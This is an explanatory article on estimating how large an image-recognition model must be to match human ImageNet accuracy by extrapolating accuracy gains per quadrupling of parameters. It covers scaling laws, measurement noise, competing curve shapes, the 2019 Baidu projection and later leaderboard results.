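# Estimating the Model Size Needed for Human-Level Recognition from Small Accuracy Gains

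## What the estimate claims and the terms it uses

Suppose an image-recognition model with 400 million parameters names the object correctly in 82% of test pictures, and the last quadrupling of its size added 2 percentage points. If people score 95%, how large must the model be to match them? Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Such forecasts are common in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples. The forecaster assumes that each further quadrupling will bring the same gain and counts how many are needed to match people. The figures in this example are invented, but real models have produced results close to the 82% and the 2 points.

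One reason to make such an estimate is to plan hardware, since people who design chips or buy computing capacity must commit money before the models that will use it exist. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu argued that if accuracy improves predictably with scale, a planner can work out how much computing a given accuracy will require. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected the model sizes needed to exceed human accuracy in five applications, including image recognition. Similar estimates can guide data purchases. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* extrapolates accuracy as the training set grows, partly to avoid collecting more data than needed, since outlining the objects in a picture by hand can take 15 to 40 seconds per object.

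Other forecasters want to know whether scale alone is enough. If someone could plausibly build a model of the required size, then scaling up an existing method may be enough to reach human-level recognition. An absurdly large size would mean that the method is probably missing something. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) makes a projection of this kind, with the added condition that the model should need no more visual experience than a person gets.

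An estimate of size can be converted into an estimate of a date if we know how fast models grow. If the largest models quadrupled in size every year, each quadrupling still needed would add a year to the estimate. Some forecasts skip size and directly extend a trend over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does this for software work. The length of tasks that AI agents complete with 80% success has doubled about every seven months, and if that continues, agents will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030.

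### Parameters and quadruplings

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them in a way determined by its parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) describes parameters as the model's "knobs", internal variables that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions, most of them weights on the connections between small processing units called neurons. The designer fixes the number of parameters before training, which then changes their values a little at a time until the network's outputs on labelled examples are close to the right answers.

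The factor of four comes from the way layers connect. In a dense layer, every input number is connected to every output number by its own weight, so a layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 numbers has a million weights. Doubling the network's width means the layer turns 2,000 numbers into 2,000, which takes four million weights. Doubling the number of layers only doubles the number of weights.

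Real networks follow this rule approximately. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) describes three models of one design, the transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. All three have 12 layers. Their widths are 192, 384 and 768, and their parameter counts are 5 million, 22 million and 86 million. The match is not exact, partly because the counts are rounded and partly because some layers grow in only one dimension when the network gets wider. The last layer, for instance, always has one output per category, so doubling the network's width only doubles that layer's parameter count.

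Researchers compare model sizes in multiples because the same number of extra parameters is a much larger proportional increase for a small model than for a large one. Adding 17 million parameters to the smallest of these transformers more than quadruples its size, producing the middle one, while adding 17 million to the largest would enlarge it by a fifth. The gain per quadrupling, written g, is the number of percentage points of accuracy added each time model size quadruples. In the example, g is 2. Some researchers instead count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each equal to about 1.66 quadruplings.

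### ImageNet and its two measures of accuracy

Most estimates of this kind for image recognition refer to ImageNet. Strictly, ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, but in accounts of accuracy the name nearly always means the smaller set used in an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built this smaller set. It has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for measuring results, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Many of the categories are narrow, including 120 dog breeds from 2012 on.

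Accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly, and error is the share it labels incorrectly. One percentage point of the 50,000 validation images is 500 images, so the 2-point gain in the example would mean 1,000 more correct labels. The hypothetical model mislabels 18% of the images, while people mislabel 5%. To match people, the model must cut its error by 13 percentage points, which means eliminating nearly three quarters of its mistakes.

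A network gives each of the 1,000 categories a score. Top-1 accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the highest-scoring category matches the label, while top-5 accuracy counts it if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories. The organisers allowed five guesses because many pictures contain several objects but each has only one label, since labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program cannot determine from the picture which of the two the label names, but with five guesses it can include both. From 2012 the contest used only top-5 accuracy.

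A model's top-5 accuracy is never lower than its top-1 accuracy and is usually a good deal higher, so 95% is much easier to reach under top-5 scoring. The example makes sense only if the 82%, the 2 points and the 95% all use the same measure.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measured results, that relates a model's error or loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct label.

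The commonest form is a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For error E and parameter count N, it reads

E = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that the researcher finds by fitting. If b were 0.5, every quadrupling of N would halve the error; smaller values of b mean slower progress. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) attaches a condition to the usual statement of these laws: loss falls as a power of model size, of data or of computation when the other two are not bottlenecks. A law fitted to parameter counts therefore describes what happens when there is plenty of data and computation to go with them.

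Many fits include one more constant, which represents the irreducible error, the error that remains however large the model becomes. Hestness, Narang and colleagues expected real applications to reach this limit eventually, since some inputs are ambiguous and some labels are wrong, but their own experiments had not reached it.

Forecasting with a fitted law means extrapolating. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) describes the procedure as finding the constants that best match the measured results, then applying the formula at scales larger than any measured. A formula can match every measured point and still be wrong beyond them. Image classifiers may need particular care because, according to *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025), they show no clear scaling laws in certain cases, and performance can level off even as the model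 or dataset keeps growing.

The 82% example is a very crude scaling law. It is a straight line on a chart of accuracy against size, where each quadrupling of size takes up the same distance along the horizontal axis. The forecaster has drawn the line through only two measurements, the model's accuracy before and after its last quadrupling. Because a straight line can be drawn through any two points, these measurements cannot be used to check whether a straight line is the right shape.

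### The argument as five premises

Written out in full, the forecast depends on five claims.

1. Human level is a known number on the test. The 95% must come from people who labelled the same kind of pictures, with the same categories and under the same scoring rule as the model. If careful measurement put people at 90%, the gap to close would be 8 points instead of 13.

2. The measured gain per quadrupling is accurate. The 2 points are the difference between two scores. The luck of which pictures landed in the validation set matters little here, since with 50,000 pictures the standard error on a score of 82% is about 0.17 points. The comparison itself is a more serious worry. If the larger model also trained for longer, or its builders tuned it with more care, then some of the 2 points came from something other than size.

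3. The gain stays constant. The next quadrupling must take the model from 82% to 84%, the one after that to 86%, and so on up to the human score. The three transformers described above did not behave this way. Their top-1 accuracies were 72.2%, 79.8% and 81.8%, so the first rough quadrupling added 7.6 points and the next added 2.0.

4. Parameters are what limits accuracy. It must be possible to enlarge the model and leave everything else alone, including the number of training pictures and their resolution, and still collect the gain. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* lists two earlier transformers for which this failed. Both learned from ImageNet's training pictures only. The one with 86 million parameters reached 77.9%, and the one with 307 million reached 76.5%.

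5. Methods do not change. Whoever builds the larger model must use the same design and the same way of training. The smaller of those two earlier transformers shows how much can depend on this. When the researchers behind the 2020 work trained a model of the same design and size with a different procedure, it scored 83.1% at the same image resolution. That is 5.2 points more with no added parameters, or over two and a half quadruplings' worth at the rate in the example.

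If all five claims hold, closing the 13-point gap at 2 points per quadrupling takes six and a half quadruplings, which gives a model of about 3.3 trillion parameters. A model of that size, built and trained in the same way as the present one, would match human accuracy on this test. This conclusion covers only one benchmark and one line of models, and it does not address whether anybody could afford to train such a model. It also depends heavily on the claim that parameters alone limit accuracy. If trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, the projected model would have around 2.6 million parameters per training picture.

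The estimate is too low if the gain shrinks as models get larger, and too high if methods improve or the human score is below 95%. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a roughly correct forecast is weak evidence that the claims behind it were true. A wrong forecast doesn't show which of the five claims was false, so each needs its own evidence.

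## The arithmetic of a fixed gain per quadrupling

The forecast of 3.3 trillion parameters comes from a short formula. Write N0 for the present model's parameter count, A0 for its accuracy, A* for the target accuracy and g for the gain per quadrupling. After k quadruplings the model has N0 × 4^k parameters and, if the gain stays constant, an accuracy of A0 + g × k. It reaches the target when k = (A* − A0)/g, so the required size is

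N = N0 × 4^((A* − A0)/g)

Orders of magnitude are easier to work with here because the answers can run to dozens of digits. Quadrupling a number multiplies it by 10^0.602, so the model must grow by 0.602 × (gap ÷ gain) orders of magnitude, where the gap is the distance in percentage points from present accuracy to the target. The example's 6.5 quadruplings come to about 3.9 orders of magnitude, a growth factor of exactly 8,192.

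Real models rarely differ in size by a factor of exactly four. To find g, the forecaster divides the difference in accuracy by the number of quadruplings between the two models. That number is the logarithm of their size ratio divided by the logarithm of 4. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained several sizes of ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks from 2015. The version with 25.6 million parameters scored 80.4% on ImageNet, and the version with 60.2 million scored 82.0%. The larger is 2.35 times the size of the smaller, or 0.62 of a quadrupling, so the 1.6-point difference gives a g of 2.6.

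The table applies the formula to the 400-million-parameter model at 82%, with a target of 95%. The last column shows how the answer changes if the target rises by one point.

| Gain per quadrupling (points) | Quadruplings needed | Growth factor | Parameters required | Effect of one more point of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 406 | 1.6 × 10^11 (160 billion) | × 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8,192 | 3.3 × 10^12 (3.3 trillion) | × 2 |
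| 1.5 | 8.7 | 165,000 | 6.6 × 10^13 (66 trillion) | × 2.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 67 million | 2.7 × 10^16 (27,000 trillion) | × 4 |

Halving the gain per quadrupling squares the growth factor, because the model needs twice as many quadruplings and doubling an exponent squares the result. If a gain of 2 requires a growth factor of 8,192, a gain of 1 requires 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million.

Even rounding the scores affects the estimate. If a source gives both scores to the nearest tenth of a point, a reported gain of 2.0 could be anywhere from 1.9, which requires 5.3 trillion parameters, to 2.1, which requires 2.1 trillion. If it gives them to the nearest whole point, the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the full range of the table.

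### Noise from the choice of test images

A model's score depends partly on which pictures happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over the whole pool, and the test only estimates it. Miller wrote for people who test language models, but the formula applies to any test that marks answers right or wrong. For n questions and an accuracy of A, written as a fraction, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

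√(A × (1 − A) / n)

For 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.17 points at 82% accuracy, as mentioned earlier, and 0.18 at 80%. If each model were tested on its own random set of that size, the errors in the two scores would be independent, and the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, about 0.25 points.

A 95% confidence interval around the 2-point gain extends nearly two standard errors each way, so the gain could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 points. At 1.5 the required model has 66 trillion parameters, and at 2.5 it has 540 billion. The choice of pictures alone leaves the required size uncertain by roughly two orders of magnitude.

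Many image tests are much smaller than ImageNet. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.2 points for each score and 1.75 for the difference, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points. The upper end gives a model of about 11 billion parameters. The lower end gives no usable estimate, because the formula is undefined at a gain of zero and a negative gain produces a model smaller than the present one (six parameters for a gain of −1). If the true gain were 2 points, a forecaster who compared the models on separate sets of 1,000 images would measure a gain of zero or less about one time in eight.

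A small test can be even less precise if its pictures come in groups, such as ten views of each of 100 objects. A model that fails on one view of an object will probably fail on others, so the test provides less information than 1,000 unrelated pictures would. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asked many questions about each passage.

Spacing the models further apart makes the estimate of g less noisy. If their sizes differ by a factor of sixteen, the forecaster divides the difference in accuracy by two to get g, which also halves the noise. But the estimate then relies more heavily on the gain being the same across the wider range.

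### Testing both models on the same images

In practice, nearly everyone who reports ImageNet accuracy uses the same 50,000 validation images, so the comparison between two models is more precise than you would expect from the figure of 0.25. If the set contains many difficult pictures, both models score lower and the difference between them changes little. The measured gain depends only on the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

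The benefit therefore depends on how often the models succeed and fail together. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If the two models in the example agree equally often, they differ on 7,500 images, with the larger model alone correct on 4,250 and the smaller alone correct on 3,250. The net difference is 1,000 images, or 2 points, with a chance error of about 86 images, or 0.17 points. Two sizes of one design probably agree more often than two models from a varied collection, which would make the error even smaller.

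In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) similarly found, using a very large number of paired comparisons of language models, that the difference between two models was about as noisy as a single model's score on many tests. For ImageNet, that rule of thumb also gives noise of about 0.17 points.

The amount by which pairing reduces the standard error varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared vision models' answers before and after changes to the images, which is also a paired test, though with one model instead of two. Pairing cut the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most severe of the other alterations. To calculate the reduction exactly, a forecaster needs to know which images each model got right, and most publications give only overall scores. Without that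 information, 0.25 is a cautious figure and 0.17 is a reasonable guess.

| How the two models were tested | Standard error of the gain | 95% range for a measured gain of 2 | Parameters required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 50,000 images | 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 540 billion to 66 trillion |
| The same 50,000 images | 0.17 | 1.66 to 2.34 | 0.9 trillion to 21 trillion |
| Separate sets of 1,000 images | 1.75 | −1.4 to 5.4 | 11 billion to no upper limit |
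| The same 1,000 images | 1.2 | −0.4 to 4.4 | 24 billion to no upper limit |

### Variation between training runs

The parameters' starting values and the order in which a network sees the pictures come from a random number generator, so changing the generator's starting number, or seed, produces a slightly different model. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much this changes ImageNet accuracy, using 50 seeds for each of three models. The standard deviation between runs was 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the best and worst runs were up to about half a point apart. Picard suspected that these figures were too low, because all the runs of a model began from the same pretrained parameters and only the final layer started from scratch.

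Later work with full training runs produced similar numbers. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 100 seeds. The average accuracy was 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range from 79.50% to 79.98%. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of the smaller ResNet-18 and found a standard deviation of 0.118 points.

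Most of this variation is the same noise that comes from the choice of images. Jordan split the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. They had mostly happened to get particular test pictures right and were hardly any better at recognising new ones. For ImageNet, Jordan estimated that the models' underlying accuracy varied between runs by 0.034 points. Adding that amount for each of the two models raises the standard error of the gain from 0.17 to 0.18. Adding the full 0.1 for each would give 0.22 but count some of the noise twice.

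The opposite mistake is to train each model several times, test every copy on the same images, and treat the spread in their scores as the whole error. Wang points out that this leaves out the noise from the choice of test questions, which here are the images. The spread would be the right measure only if we cared about just those 50,000 images.

Training noise matters more in some settings. When Jordan tested the same 1,000 networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings instead of photographs, the underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.257 points between runs. For two models, that would add a standard error of 0.36 points to the gain, twice the noise from all other sources on the ordinary test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds for certified robustness, the share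 of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small alteration will change the model's answer. With that much variation, a gain measured from single runs would be useless.

Selection adds a bias that standard errors don't account for. The ResNet-50 that Wightman and colleagues used as their reference came from one seed and scored 0.13 points above the average of the 100 seeds. If the larger model in the example also scored 0.13 points above its average, that average would be 81.87%, so the gain would fall to 1.87 points and the gap would widen to 13.13. The required size would double, to 6.8 trillion parameters.

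The training procedure can change the gain far more than the seed does. The transformers of 22 million and 86 million parameters described earlier scored 79.8% and 81.8%. Wightman and colleagues retrained both designs with procedures they had developed for ResNet-50. The two models scored 79.6% and 79.8% with the procedure that makes 300 passes through the training pictures, and 80.6% and 80.4% with the one that makes 600. Extrapolating the original scores to 95% gives a model of about 800 billion parameters, while extrapolating the 300-pass scores gives one of about 5 × 10^53. The 600-pass scores give no estimate because the larger model did worse.

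These results don't show that size had stopped helping. The researchers had not adjusted their procedures for other designs, and they warned that larger models generally need stronger regularisation (measures that stop a network from fitting its training pictures too closely). But a forecaster who had seen only the 79.6% and 79.8% could not have known this from the scores or the standard error.

### Why the error is lopsided

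Overestimating the gain throws the forecast off by a larger factor than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true gain is 1.5 points instead of 2, the required model is 20 times larger than the forecast. If it is 2.5, the model is only 6 times smaller. With an error of a full point, the model is 8,192 times larger if the true gain is 1 and 20 times smaller if it is 3. This happens because the exponent contains 1/g, where g is the gain, and 1/g changes slowly when g is large but rises steeply as g approaches zero.

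A small error in g shifts the answer by approximately 0.602 × gap ÷ g² orders of magnitude per point of error. In the example, that is about 2 orders of magnitude per point, so the standard error of 0.18 shifts the answer by about a third of an order of magnitude. If the gain were 1, the same error would shift it four times as far. The shift is also proportional to the gap, so a forecast from 88.5%, which is half as far from the target, would be half as uncertain in orders of magnitude.

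Fitted scaling laws have the same weakness. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast more uncertain the further it is, on a logarithmic scale, from the measured sizes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) demonstrates this with independent fits, each based on 128 training runs of models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The fits differed only in which runs they included, and they agreed well near the data but diverged further away. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that scaling-law predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy had larger errors on language benchmarks with noisier scores.

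Statisticians call this calculation inverse prediction. It fits a line and then finds the input at which the line reaches a chosen output. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why the usual summary of the result fails. The number of quadruplings is a ratio with the noisy gain in its denominator. If the error in the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance, because denominators close to zero, however rare, produce ratios too large to average out. Raising 4 to the power of that ratio, to get the required increase in model size, makes the problem worse.

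Suppose, for example, that a forecaster considers gains of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 equally likely. The average of the five required sizes is 5.4 × 10^15 parameters, but more than 99% of it comes from the gain of 1, and the other four sizes are far below the average. The median is 3.3 trillion parameters, the size required at a gain of 2. If the forecaster instead draws thousands of random gains from a normal distribution and averages the resulting sizes, the average can depend mainly on the smallest positive gain in the sample.

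The median and a range do not have this problem. As long as the gain is clearly positive, a larger gain always means a smaller model, so the forecaster can put the ends of the interval for g into the formula to get the ends of the interval for N. Where the interval for g includes zero, as it does in the 1,000-image tests, the range for N has no upper limit. Franz cites a proof that any method which always returns a finite range for such a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. In that case, the forecaster should report that the tests reveal very little about the size required.

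It can also help to start from a model size and calculate the gain needed to reach the target. Suppose a company could afford at most 10 trillion parameters. The example model would need to gain at least 1.78 points per quadrupling to reach 95% at that size. The measured gain of 2 is a little over one standard error above that. Stated this way, the uncertainty is symmetrical again, and the forecaster can say that 10 trillion parameters would probably be enough if the other premises hold.

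### Sensitivity to the target

Raising the target by one point adds 1/g quadruplings, which multiplies the required size by 4^(1/g). With a gain of 2 points, the size doubles. Changing the gain by a quarter of a point can have a larger effect, so the estimate is less sensitive to the target than to the gain. But the target is often uncertain by several points because the human accuracy figure is itself doubtful. If people scored 90% instead of 95%, the required model would be 32 times smaller with a gain of 2 points, falling from 3.3 trillion parameters to about 100 billion. With a gain of 1 point, it would be 1,024 times smaller.

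The choice of target can greatly affect other forecasts too. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet. The computation needed halved every 7.72 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, but every 0.67 months for a target of 88%.

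## The shape of the accuracy curve

The forecast's third premise, that every quadrupling of model size brings the same gain, cannot hold forever because accuracy cannot pass 100%. In the running example, a model with 100 million parameters scores 80% and one with 400 million scores 82%. A straight line through those results reaches 100% after nine more quadruplings, at about 105 trillion parameters, and 102% after the tenth. The line also fails for small models, since it gives a model with a single parameter an accuracy of 53% on a test where random guessing scores 0.1%.

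So the gain has to shrink at some point. If it stayed steady up to 95%, the forecast would be unaffected. Where it starts to shrink depends on the shape of the curve relating accuracy to model size, and at least four shapes are plausible.

### Four curves through the same two results

Below, k is the number of quadruplings beyond 400 million parameters, so the required size is 400 million × 4^k. E is the error in percent, so the target of 95% accuracy means E = 5.

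The straight line adds 2 points per quadrupling, so a 13-point gain needs k = 13/2 = 6.5 quadruplings, which gives the 3.3 trillion parameters calculated earlier. Some researchers have described real results this way. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues noted with some surprise that Sun and colleagues had found image accuracy rising with the logarithm of the number of training pictures.

A power law treats the same two results as a fall in error from 20% to 18%, a ratio of 0.9. Each quadrupling removes a tenth of whatever error remains:

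E = 18 × 0.9^k

Setting E to 5 gives 0.9^k = 5/18, so k = log(5/18) / log(0.9) = 12.16, and the model needs about 8 × 10^15 parameters. In the earlier notation, the exponent b is 0.076. The gain from each quadrupling shrinks from 1.8 points for the next one to 1.6 for the one after it, and to only about half a point near the target.

Adding irreducible error to the power law makes the target harder to reach. Suppose 4% of the test pictures will defeat any model. The error that size can remove then falls from 16 points to 14, a ratio of 0.875, and the curve is

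E = 4 + 14 × 0.875^k

To reach 5%, the removable part must fall from 14 points to 1. That takes k = log(1/14) / log(0.875) = 19.76, which corresponds to about 3 × 10^20 parameters.

The last curve uses the odds of a correct answer, the number of pictures a model gets right for each one it gets wrong. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and at 82% they are 4.56 to 1. If every quadrupling multiplies the odds by 1.139, the logarithm of the odds rises in equal steps, and accuracy can approach 100% but never pass it. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, so k = log(19/4.56) / log(1.139) = 10.98 and the model needs about 1.6 × 10^15 parameters.

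| Curve | Effect of each quadrupling | Accuracy at 1.6 billion | Accuracy at 102 billion | Parameters for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | adds 2 points | 84.00% | 90.0% | 3.3 × 10^12 |
| Constant steps in log-odds | multiplies the odds by 1.139 | 83.84% | 88.5% | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| Power law | removes 10% of the error | 83.80% | 88.2% | 8 × 10^15 |
| Power law, 4% floor | removes 12.5% of the error above 4% | 83.75% | 87.8% | 3 × 10^20 |
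| Power law, 6% floor | removes 14.3% of the error above 6% | 83.71% | 87.5% | never reached |

All of these curves pass exactly through both results, but the finite model sizes they predict for human-level recognition differ by eight orders of magnitude. Training a third model, four times larger again at 1.6 billion parameters, would hardly help to choose between them. At that size, the curves other than the straight line predict accuracies within 0.13 points of each other, and the noise in a single measured gain is about 0.17 points. The straight line's prediction is clearly different from the rest at 102 billion parameters, but checking it there requires training a model 256 times the size of the one with 400 million.

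The required model size rises steeply as the floor approaches the target. A floor of 2% puts it at 1.4 × 10^17 parameters, and a floor of 4.9% puts it at about 2 × 10^29. If the floor is 5% or higher, no model size reaches the target. Wrong labels are one source of such a floor. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. The floor need not equal that share, because a model can learn to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

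### Five sizes of one real family

Real families of models offer a partial test of the four shapes. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard *Image Classification on ImageNet* includes five sizes of MAWS, a transformer family from 2023. It gives parameter counts for the three largest. For the two smallest, the table uses the leaderboard's counts for other models of the same designs.

| Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Gain per quadrupling since the previous size |
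|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 86.8% | |
| 307 million | 88.8% | 2.2 points |
| 650 million | 89.5% | 1.3 points |
| 2 billion | 89.8% | 0.4 points |
| 6.5 billion | 90.1% | 0.4 points |

A forecaster who had seen only the two smallest models would have measured a gain of 2.2 points, close to the figure in the running example. Extended from those two models, the straight line predicts 93.6% for the model with 6.5 billion parameters. Constant steps in log-odds predict 92.5%, the plain power law predicts 92.4%, and power laws with floors of 4% and 6% predict 92.0% and 91.6%. The model scored 90.1%, so all five predictions were too high, and the straight line had the largest error.

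Someone who started with the three largest models might have drawn the opposite conclusion about the curve's shape. Their accuracy rises by an almost constant 0.36 points or so with each quadrupling of model size, so a straight line fits the scores very well. Extending that line to 95% accuracy gives about 10^18 parameters. A power law also fits the three scores to within rounding, but it gives about 3 × 10^21 parameters.

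A power law with an error floor can match all five scores to within about a tenth of a point, but only if the floor is near 9.8%, which would cap accuracy at about 90.2%. Other models have passed 91% on the same pictures, so the fitted floor can't be a property of ImageNet. It probably reflects something the models in this family share, such as their training data.

Hestness and colleagues saw a similar effect in machine translation. When they fixed a model's size and added training text, its error levelled off as the model ran out of capacity, and a power law plus a constant fit the results closely. When they chose the best model size for each amount of text, the error kept falling over a wider range. A floor in a fitted curve may mark the point where something other than the quantity being scaled began to limit accuracy.

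### The 2019 projection for images

The most explicit published projection is Baidu's from 2019, mentioned at the start, which rests on experiments the same laboratory reported in 2017. In the image experiments, Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets with between 89,000 and 121 million parameters on subsets of ImageNet containing from 1 to 800 pictures per category. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest validation error. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks did little better than guessing. With more pictures, error fell as a power of their number, with an exponent of −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5. Doubling the data thus cut top-1 error by 19% and top-5 error by 29%.

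Theory could not predict these exponents. Most earlier derivations gave −0.5 or −1, while the values measured on real tasks were between −0.07 and −0.35. Changes in network design lowered the whole curve but left the exponent about the same, which encouraged the researchers to treat the exponent as a stable property of the task.

The 2019 projection uses two formulas. In the first, the error ε, written as a fraction, depends on the number of training examples m:

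ε ≈ α × m^β

In the second, the number of parameters p needed to fit that much data grows more slowly than the data:

p ≈ σ × m^γ

For image classification, Hestness and colleagues used α = 15.0, β = −0.309, σ = 0.02 and γ = 0.57, where γ stands here for the model-size exponent. They took 19.4% as the current best error, from about 1.3 million training pictures. This matches the first formula, which gives 15.0 × 1,300,000^(−0.309) = 0.194. They set a target error of 5%, based on specialists' advice and earlier estimates of irreducible error.

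Cutting the error from 19.4% to 5% means dividing it by 3.88. The data must therefore grow by a factor of 3.88^(1/0.309), which is about 80 with these rounded inputs. The published factor is 81, which brings the dataset to 103 million pictures. The model must grow by a factor of 81^0.57, or about 12, and its published size is 732 million parameters. That implies a starting model of about 60 million parameters, roughly the size of the larger ResNet in the previous section.

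This is a power law, like one of the four curves above, but it is far steeper. Combining the two formulas makes error proportional to the parameter count to the power −0.54, compared with −0.076 in the running example. Quadrupling the parameter count would more than halve the error, raising accuracy from 80.6% to nearly 91%. The projected gain is this large because the projection also multiplies the training data by about 11 at every quadrupling, whereas the simple forecast does not specify the amount of data.

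The answer depends heavily on β. The table repeats the calculation with two smaller exponents and leaves everything else alone.

| Exponent β | Growth in data | Training pictures | Growth in model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.309 | 81 times | 103 million | 12 times | 732 million |
| −0.2 | 880 times | 1.1 billion | 48 times | 2.9 billion |
| −0.1 | 773,000 times | 990 billion | 2,270 times | 136 billion |

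Halving the exponent squares the growth factor, as halving the gain per quadrupling did for the straight line. The target would still have been within practical reach at an exponent of −0.2, but at −0.1 the project would need about a trillion labelled pictures.

The projection also leaves out irreducible error. If that error is 4% and the rest falls with the same exponent, the removable error would have to drop from 15.4 points to 1. This would require increasing the data by a factor of about 7,000 and the model by a factor of 155, to about 9 billion parameters.

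The language results show how much growth a small exponent requires. For models that predict the next word, β was −0.066. Hestness and colleagues projected that lowering the loss by only about a quarter, from 3.37 to a target of 2.48 (in nats per word, a logarithmic unit), would take 100 times the data and a model 23 times larger, with 23.8 billion parameters. For models that predict the next character, β was −0.092, and the loss had to fall by a little under half. The required model size grew almost in proportion to the data, with an exponent of 0.89, compared with 0.57 for images. They projected that reaching the target would take 971 times the data and a model 456 times larger, with 146 billion parameters. Image recognition needed the largest relative reduction but less growth than either language task, because its error fell much faster with data.

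### What happened to the 5% target

As of late 2026, no published model has reached 5% top-1 error on the standard ImageNet test with the original labels. Models of about the size projected to reach that error appeared quickly. OpenCodePapers lists a network with 829 million parameters from June 2019, the year of the projection, with an accuracy of 86.4%. Its 13.6% error was a large improvement on 19.4% but still nearly three times the target. Later models of similar size reduced the error to about 10%. Florence, with 893 million parameters, reached 90.05% accuracy in 2021, and the MAWS model with 650 million reached 89.5% in 2023.

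Larger models have not closed the gap. The table follows the leading results since the projection, with dates and sizes mostly from the leaderboard.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FixResNeXt-101 | 829 million | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| November 2019 | EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student training | 480 million | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| March 2020 | EfficientNet-L2, Meta Pseudo Labels training | 480 million | 90.2% | 9.8% |
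| March 2022 | BASIC-L, averaged from several training runs | 2.44 billion | 90.98% | 9.0% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 2.1 billion | 91.0% | 9.0% |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L, Lion optimiser | 2.44 billion | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | – | 92.4% | 7.6% |

Model size explains little of this history. The record rose from 86.4% to 90.2% while the leading model became smaller, and the next 0.8 points came with more than four times the parameters. In 2023, Chen, Liang and colleagues raised BASIC-L's accuracy from 90.9% to 91.1% without adding parameters by changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. They found the new optimiser, Lion, through a computer search described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*.

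*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports the highest figure, 92.4%, for a network trained on pictures, video, sound, text and depth measurements and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The paper gives no parameter count beside the score, but it compares the network with an ordinary image transformer enlarged to a similar size. Enlarging that transformer raised its accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%.

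Which model holds the record in 2026 depends on which models are counted. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a tracker updated in May, leaves out OmniVec and puts CoCa first. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) uses EVA-02, the leading model in timm, a widely used software library. EVA-02 is a transformer with about 300 million parameters, and Codesota lists its accuracy as 90.06%. The top score has not risen since 2023 by any of these counts.

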